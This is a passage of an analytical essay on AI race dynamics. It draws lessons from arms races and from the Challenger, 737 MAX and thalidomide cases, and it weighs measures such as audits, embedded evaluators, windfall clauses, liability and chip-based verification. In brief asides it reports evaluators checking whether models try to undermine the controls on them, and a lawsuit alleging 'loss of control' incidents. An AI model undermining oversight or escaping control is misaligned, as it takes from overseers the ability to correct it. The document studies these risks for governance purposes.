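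The INF Treaty is the most successful agreement in the table, but it is also the case least like a race, because it limited weapons that both sides already had and could count. An agreement on AGI would come before anyone had AGI, as the Baruch Plan came before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and at least one side would have to give up hope of an advantage.

The main objection to all these comparisons is that AI is a different kind of technology. It is useful for almost everything, and private companies build most of it for paying customers. Kreps observes that states could count nuclear weapons, whereas people can copy, hide or selectively reveal software. Limiting large AI models might harm hospitals and banks, which banning a class of missile did not. Governments also controlled the money and the schedule in the Manhattan Project and the race to the moon. An American president who wanted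 to slow AI down today would have to restrain several companies whose investors expect growth.

These differences have mixed effects on the pressure to race. A company can make money from a model that comes second, so commercial AI developers may have less reason to race than wartime governments did. AI developers also publish test results and sell their systems to each other's customers, which reveals more about their progress than the Soviet Union revealed about its missiles. Training the largest models still requires data centres that are hard to hide.

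Another weakness is the choice of cases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the forum essay *Are you really in a race?* both warn against assuming that one is in a race, using the German bomb and the missile gap, where the rival turned out to be far behind. The hydrogen bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme would support the opposite lesson. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the United States, and Western governments underestimated the biological weapons programme. The Bulletin itself accepts that some crash programmes are justified. Five of the six historical cases in the table also involve the same two countries, so they are not independent tests of how rivals behave.

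A single case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The German bomb project proves that able people can spend years racing a rival who has dropped out. The INF Treaty proves that enemies can agree to let each other's inspectors into their factories. The historical record is also bound to make races look safer than they are in one respect, because if any of them had ended in a catastrophe for everyone, nobody would be here to study it.

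## What do industrial accidents show about pressure passed from one party to the next?

Much of what we know about the nuclear and space races comes from memoirs and from files that governments kept secret for decades. After a fatal industrial accident, investigators can obtain internal documents and question witnesses within months. Their findings let us trace how one decision influenced another. But investigators know which warning turned out to be right, while the people they questioned had to pick it out from many that turned out to be wrong.

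### The shuttle's launch schedule

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but the cold had made them too stiff to do so in time.

In 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle America's main launcher for military and civilian missions. NASA promised routine and economical flights, which meant flying often, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the nine flights of 1985 already strained the programme.

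Customers expected NASA to launch their satellites on time, but NASA never penalised them for changing their plans. One customer's request for a later date changed the cargo of four flights. Each late change delayed the teams that prepared a flight, and the astronauts lost training time because their training came last. Some contract workers at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week.

In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission blamed US reliance on a single launcher for "a relentless pressure" to fly more often. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites, but that competition was not the main source of the pressure.

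### The call on the night before the launch

Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more soot had leaked past an O-ring than on any other. In a conference call that evening, the company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

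George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. At some point that night, he remarked that NASA might have to wait until April with such a rule. But Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

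Instead, its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it.

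The burden of proof had reversed during the call. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had tried that night to show that its equipment was not ready: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Since the evidence was inconclusive, whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Suppose an engineer sees a 10 per cent chance that a seal will fail. This doubt stops the launch if NASA must be 99 per cent sure that the seal will hold before it launches, but not if NASA must be 99 per cent sure that the seal will fail before it stops the launch.

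The evidence was stronger than it seemed during the call. One flight with a leak had launched at 75°F, so temperature did not appear decisive. The Commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights.

The warning went no higher than Marshall. One manager there suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided against it. Reinartz and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him, knew that Thiokol had objected. Nobody had invited a safety officer to the call with Thiokol. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's head of safety reported to the director of science and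 engineering, whose deputy was Hardy.

The participants disagreed about how much pressure there was. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy called the discussion normal, and Mason said the criticism had made little difference to him. After seven deaths, all three had reason to play down the pressure. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". NASA was considering a second booster supplier at the time, which gave Thiokol another reason to please the agency, but this does not prove that the managers had the potential competitor in mind.

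### Had the damage become normal?

The Commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell their superiors. This view has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found no managers who knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule. In her account, engineers and managers found unexpected damage, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

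Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits her account. From the tenth flight onwards, more than half of the missions had leaks or erosion in these joints, but the booster project stopped treating and logging erosion as an anomaly. After worse damage to a similar joint in 1985, Mulloy put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. The Commission wrote that managers had finally treated the fault as "an acceptable flight risk". Boisjoly's own charts that night included the reasons for continuing to fly in normal weather.

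The two explanations call for different remedies. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. If so, NASA mainly needed better ways to pass bad news upward. If Vaughan is right, the same officials might have heard that the damage was within past experience and accepted it, as everyone below them had. NASA would then have needed limits set in advance, and outsiders to notice when it changed those limits. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. NASA had reformed its reporting after Challenger, yet its managers had again come to accept a recurring fault, foam that broke off the fuel tank.

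In Vaughan's explanation, a tight schedule can, over several years, change what an organisation considers safe without anyone choosing speed over safety. If competition changed an AI company's standards in this way, an investigator might find no memo about skipping a test because of a competitor.

Her account is weaker at explaining why Thiokol changed its position within one evening. Its engineers did object to this launch, and its managers overruled them only after the customer had criticised their recommendation.

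### How a rival's aircraft led to the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. It also ordered 200 737s, half of them with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally decided to offer. The next month, Boeing launched the 737 with new engines as the MAX and dropped the idea of an entirely new aircraft.

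Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots in flight simulators. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training for the 737 MAX, and avoiding that requirement became a goal of the programme. In 2013 managers rejected an additional speed indicator partly to avoid the requirement, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee.

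The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two of that type. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

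Staff felt the schedule pressure too. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

### Checking one's own employer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these representatives at Boeing, 39 per cent of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee found that several warnings about MCAS reached them but not the FAA:

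- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this test, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

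In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version of MCAS with more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version until after the first crash. The Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had had the same problem the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be on the flight deck told the crew which switches to use. That flight's captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

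Competition from Airbus clearly affected Boeing's decision to update the 737 quickly, but its part in the faults of MCAS is less certain. Even a company without rivals would like to save its customers the cost of pilot training. Some errors were technical, especially the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, and a badly repaired sensor contributed to the first crash. The Committee's Republicans called the findings "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules, which would mean the rules allowed Boeing to withhold important warnings.

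### How Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days if the FDA did not object. Kelsey could restart the 60-day period by finding the application incomplete, and she did so repeatedly.

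Merrell's representatives contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She then asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide would not harm an unborn child, but the company could not provide any. That November, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

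Canada's regulator also had the authority to refuse the drug but approved it, so authority alone was not enough. Kelsey was also lucky that proof of harm emerged only 14 months after the application, because her superiors might have given in if it had taken five years. She is famous because she was right. A reviewer who delayed a useful medicine for equally good reasons could have caused deaths without attracting much attention.

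### Authority, money and information

| | Challenger | 737 MAX | Thalidomide in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it? | Thiokol's managers and NASA's | Boeing's managers and the FAA | Kelsey and her superiors |
| Who paid those doing the checking? | NASA, which was also Thiokol's customer | Boeing, for much of the work | The government |
| Did the warning reach whoever decided? | It reached Thiokol's managers, but not Aldrich or Moore | Mostly not the FAA | Yes, Kelsey read it herself |
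| Who had to prove their case? | In the final call, the engineers who objected | Boeing, which did much of the checking itself | Merrell |

Thiokol's managers had the warning and the power to act on it, but their income depended on the customer that wanted to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a separate team at NASA, with its own managers and budget, now checks any software on which astronauts' lives depend. Marshall's head of safety did not have separate managers in 1986, and Boeing's representatives had neither separate managers nor funding of their own. Kelsey's managers and funding were independent of Merrell.

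But public money does not guarantee independence. The FAA did not depend on Boeing for its budget, yet its managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor on lightning protection for another aircraft. In a draft internal survey from 2020, many FAA safety staff said their leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

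### Where the comparison with AGI fails

The FAA and the FDA had the legal power to keep a product off the market, but developers don't need approval from any American agency to release a frontier AI model. Developers also judge most safety tests themselves. Boeing had a similar arrangement, but the FAA could take back the work it had delegated, and it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

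The two crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and airlines could buy from Airbus instead, but the risk of such a loss did not make Boeing careful enough. After an AGI catastrophe there would be no unharmed rival to buy from, so market pressure would do even less to make companies careful. Unlike Thiokol's managers, who were not on the shuttle, an AI company's managers could be among the victims, which might make them more cautious.

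Engineers knew how an O-ring could fail. They had measured erosion to a thousandth of an inch and knew the lowest temperature at which they had experience. An AI evaluator who fears that people will lose control of a system has no comparable record, so if objectors had to prove the danger, the evaluator would almost always lose. Kelsey's position was closer to the evaluator's, because she did not know how thalidomide would do its worst harm and objected that evidence was missing. But she could tell Merrell what evidence she wanted, while nobody can yet specify a set of tests that would show an AGI to be safe.

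## What could weaken the pressure?

When Frances Kelsey of the FDA held up thalidomide, Merrell could not lose the American market to a competitor that skipped her review, because every company that wanted to sell a new drug there needed the FDA's approval. By contrast, a frontier AI developer that waits cannot count on its rivals to wait too.

Proposals for easing the pressure act on different parts of the race. Some would shrink the prize for coming first, reduce the number of rivals or make them less hostile. Others would let rivals see more of each other's work, or make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. The proposals also differ in whom they bind, how easily others can check them, and whether they limit speed or only add safety effort:

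| Measure | What it changes | Whom it binds | Can others check it? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | What others can see | Companies that invite them | Partly, through published reports | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary audits) | Safety effort, and what auditors can see | Six American companies, by promise | Partly | No |
| Windfall clause (the winner gives away part of its profits) | The prize | Companies that sign | Only once somebody wins | Indirectly |
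| Merged or joint projects | The number of rivals | Members | Yes, from inside | Indirectly |
| Promise to help a rival that is close to AGI | Hostility, and the number of rivals | The company that makes it | Hardly | For that company |
| Liability for damage | Who bears the harm | Anyone the courts can reach | Yes, after the damage | Indirectly |
| Speed limit checked through chips | Speed, and what rivals can see | Countries that join | Yes, while training needs large data centres | Yes |
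| Threat of sabotage | The prize for racing alone | States whose projects a rival can reach | Only if projects are visible | Yes, if rivals believe it |

### The promises of September 2026

In his essay on pacing, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the first. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Only the second and third steps would limit speed, and Amodei called the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

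On 29 September, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
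- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, nothing in the Accord is law. It doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Gan adds that it contains no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

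The American government has relied on such promises before. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the scheme as a continuation of that approach.

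Better audits could lower the danger without slowing anyone down. Suppose that, in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But each laboratory would then have less to fear from going faster. They would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 per cent. Under these assumptions the audits still help, but the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

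### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

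UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is also allowed to tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it must stay secret. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

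OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They investigate whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning or controlling them, or their successors.
- Transluce has six weeks to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
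- METR studies alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire analyses models during training to find faults. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish what it discovers.

Sam Altman promised that the assessors would have "employee-like access", but they can see only some of the material OpenAI's researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the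 team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

An assessor who could read engineers' messages might spot an early clue such as the network traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May, but one who sees only the documents for an agreed study probably would not. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

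Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge. He also gave OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to. No law required it to act, but it was under some pressure. California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

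Most of the Accord had still not taken effect in early December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees are to meet by then.

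Evaluators could also make pacing easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but only if they reported an unreleased model's capabilities soon after the company built it. METR's terms at Anthropic may allow this. At OpenAI, the four assessors are studying whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice, so their reports may reveal little about how far ahead the next model is.

### Making first place worth less

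A developer has less reason to hurry when the reward for coming first is smaller. In Gan's model, if the prize for leadership made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the three laboratories would cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to about 8 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent.

The windfall clause described earlier is one way to shrink the prize, and a leading company can gain by signing it. Suppose two teams in the 2013 model of Armstrong and his co-authors have full enmity and public capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. Without a clause, the leader's safety level and expected payoff are both 0.3.

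If both pledge half the prize to causes they value 60 per cent as much as their own profits, the rival would gain less from overtaking and would also benefit from a safe result, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.48. The prize is worth only 0.8 to the winner after the donation, but the leader is more likely to receive it. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.38 and its rival's from 0 to 0.14, according to the formulas of Bova and colleagues.

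A leader that is more than 0.8 ahead would refuse the same deal, since it is already fairly safe and would only be giving money away. Companies therefore have the most reason to sign when the race is close, which is also when it is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. That way, no company risks being the only one to give up part of the prize.

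The calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise, which a court might be unable to enforce. A clause that transferred shares to a trust in advance would be easier to enforce than a promise to pay later. Either arrangement might also not cover the whole prize, because some competitors may want influence or fame more than money.

### Fewer rivals

If two laboratories merge, neither can lose the prize to the other, and the merged laboratory bears a larger share of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, two laboratories would put only 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be a little over 50 per cent instead of 75. With four or five laboratories, capability research would use all the computing power the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 81 per cent.

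A joint project could go further by bringing all the leading developers together. Its members would see each other's work, and they could all pause for a year without any member overtaking the others. A purely American project, however, would leave out Chinese developers. It would reduce the number of American competitors, but it could worsen the contest between the two countries by convincing the Chinese government that the United States meant to win the race to AGI.

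In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals believed this promise, a leading project could slow down at the most dangerous moment with less fear of being overtaken, because OpenAI would be helping it.

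However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI to deserve help. The best American models are separated by weeks or months, so several companies could claim to be that rival. OpenAI's investors would also have reason to resist, since they invested in a company that competes. And extra researchers and computers could make AGI arrive sooner, unless the two companies agreed to use them for safety.

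### Making developers pay for harm

Liability addresses the externality directly by holding developers responsible for the harm they cause others. In the earlier example based on *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each player's payoff was 50 higher if it deployed AGI first rather than second. The 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe deterred neither player, because each would lose 200 whoever caused it.

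Suppose the player who deploys must also pay damages if there is a catastrophe. Only that player pays them, so they do not cancel out. Once the damages exceed 125, 40 per cent of them is more than the advantage of 50, and waiting is better.

Deterring deployment takes larger damages when the prize is larger. *Strategic Preemption* finds that liability removes the "suicide region" when it equals the combined loss of both players, which is 400 here. A player would then deploy first only if the prize were above about 283, the point at which the expected prize just covers the cost of deployment and both players' expected loss. These figures leave out losses to people outside the race, so damages that covered those too would have to be higher.

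No court could collect damages after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption* argues that liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, and the precautions against survivable and unsurvivable failures are largely the same. Liability does help to prevent survivable disasters, but its effect is limited because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would raise the expected payment somewhat, although no insurer could pay $50 trillion either.

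Courts can also act on smaller incidents that reveal the same carelessness. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a test of this, though its claims remain allegations. If states and victims regularly won such cases, a developer would pay for weak controls long before a catastrophe. The same law would apply to every company doing business in the state, so a careful developer would not be at a disadvantage there.

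### Checking speed through the chips

A limit on speed is worth little if a rival can break it unnoticed. Software is easy to hide, but training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Verification through hardware would use this in several stages:

1. Chip makers and buyers register who owns the chips and where they are.
2. The chips, or devices attached to them, keep a record of the work they do.
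3. An inspector picks parts of the record at random and repeats the calculations, to see whether they give the recorded result.
4. The inspector compares all the recorded work with what the registered chips could have done, and asks about any gap.

The inspector would not need to repeat much of the work. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of its records, checking 300 at random would give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. To protect trade secrets, the inspector could check the records inside the developer's data centre, on a machine that both sides had examined.

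The most obvious way to cheat on the agreement is to use unregistered chips, including those sold before it began. As methods improve, a given model also needs fewer chips, until a forbidden project fits into an ordinary data centre. Research can also be hard to tell from normal business, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers, and on the chip this looks much like serving customers.

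*Strategic Preemption* predicts that verification would slow the race while AGI was still some way off but become unstable near the end, when a short secret effort could decide who wins. It suggests combining verification with a shared prize, so that there would be less to gain from a last-minute dash. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a moratorium could be in every state's interest and still fail because nobody could verify it.

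### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other with threats of sabotage, which would not require an agreement. A state would first spy on a rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, and attack its data centres openly only if that failed. In the resulting stand-off, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would hold back because it expected rivals to disable its project anyway.

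The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if sabotage is not certain. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 0.80 by racing alone and 0.70 if both hold back. Suppose a state whose project is sabotaged gets 0.50. Racing alone is then worse than both holding back if the chance of sabotage is above one in three.

Nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, the launch of a missile. An AI project has no equivalent, so each state would have to guess when a rival had moved from ordinary improvements to an attempt at superintelligence. It could start a war by attacking over an ordinary commercial model, or wait until the rival had already won. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the stages of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. But the threat of attack also gives states a reason to bury or scatter their data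 centres, which would make progress harder to see and verification harder to agree on.

### Would slowing down together be legal?

Even if the heads of the leading companies all wanted to slow down, American competition law might stop them from agreeing to do so. The law generally treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself. Courts judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

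This suspicion is reasonable. If three companies agreed to release a new model once a year instead of four times, they would save billions on training, and their customers could not get anything better elsewhere. The companies could call this a safety measure whether or not it made anyone safer.

A joint standard for testing dangerous abilities is easier to defend. Gan says US Department of Justice guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on common standards. A shared limit on capability research falls somewhere in between. It sets no prices and could free computers to serve customers, but they would wait longer for better models. Gan thinks the law could distinguish such limits from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm that Gan cites says even the regular meetings planned under the Accord may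 raise concerns.

If a government set the limit, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and officials would decide how strict it was. A company can also slow down without an agreement and see whether others follow, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Who would gain power from a slower race?

Rules can protect the companies already in the lead. If a law required audits that cost $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. The six signatories of the Accord are among the companies best able to pay, and they will also write the first standards.

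A law could exempt AI systems below a certain level of capability, which would spare most start-ups, but it would still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier. In most models of the race, that barrier is part of what reduces the danger, because companies take fewer risks when they have fewer rivals. There is therefore a trade-off between a safe race and an open market, unless a common rule on speed makes the number of competitors less important.

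Merging projects is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the only AGI could have more power than any company or government has had. Keeping companies separate but under the same limit on development speed would avoid this concentration of power, though it would require more inspection. If many countries shared the benefits of AGI, it would also be less alarming for one project to control the technology.

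### Rivals outside the agreement

American officials most often object that China would carry on. Voluntary audits in the United States do not bind Chinese developers, and an American court would not either. Amodei proposes slowing down only within the American lead. That lead is half a year or more, which leaves room for several pauses like OpenAI's but not for one lasting years.

Shared checks have attracted some interest in China. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), along with European researchers. The report recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests, verify each other's commitments and report incidents jointly. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

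This falls far short of a promise to slow down. The contributors do not speak for their companies or for China's government, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not among those listed. The report leaves out military AI and focuses on safety checks rather than the pace of development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work underlies much of the published doubt that China is racing, is one of its two leaders. Still, joint incident reports would be an easy way for the two countries to test whether they can share sensitive information at all, before either had to trust the other to keep to a limit on the pace of AI development.

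In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that a company is more willing to cooperate in this way if it trusts the others to do the same, gains more when everyone cooperates, and loses more when nobody does. It also helps if the company would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by exploiting the others' restraint. They recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, and correcting false beliefs about how hostile the competition is.

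Small changes to these conditions can greatly reduce how much rivals need to trust each other. In the assurance game described earlier, each side should hold back only if it is more than about 64 per cent sure that the other will. Suppose the winner had to give a fifth of its prize to the loser. Winning would then be worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing 0.4 instead of 0.2. A side would gain less by racing alone and lose less by holding back alone. Each would need to be only about 21 per cent sure that the other would hold back, provided that both believed the winner would hand over the share.
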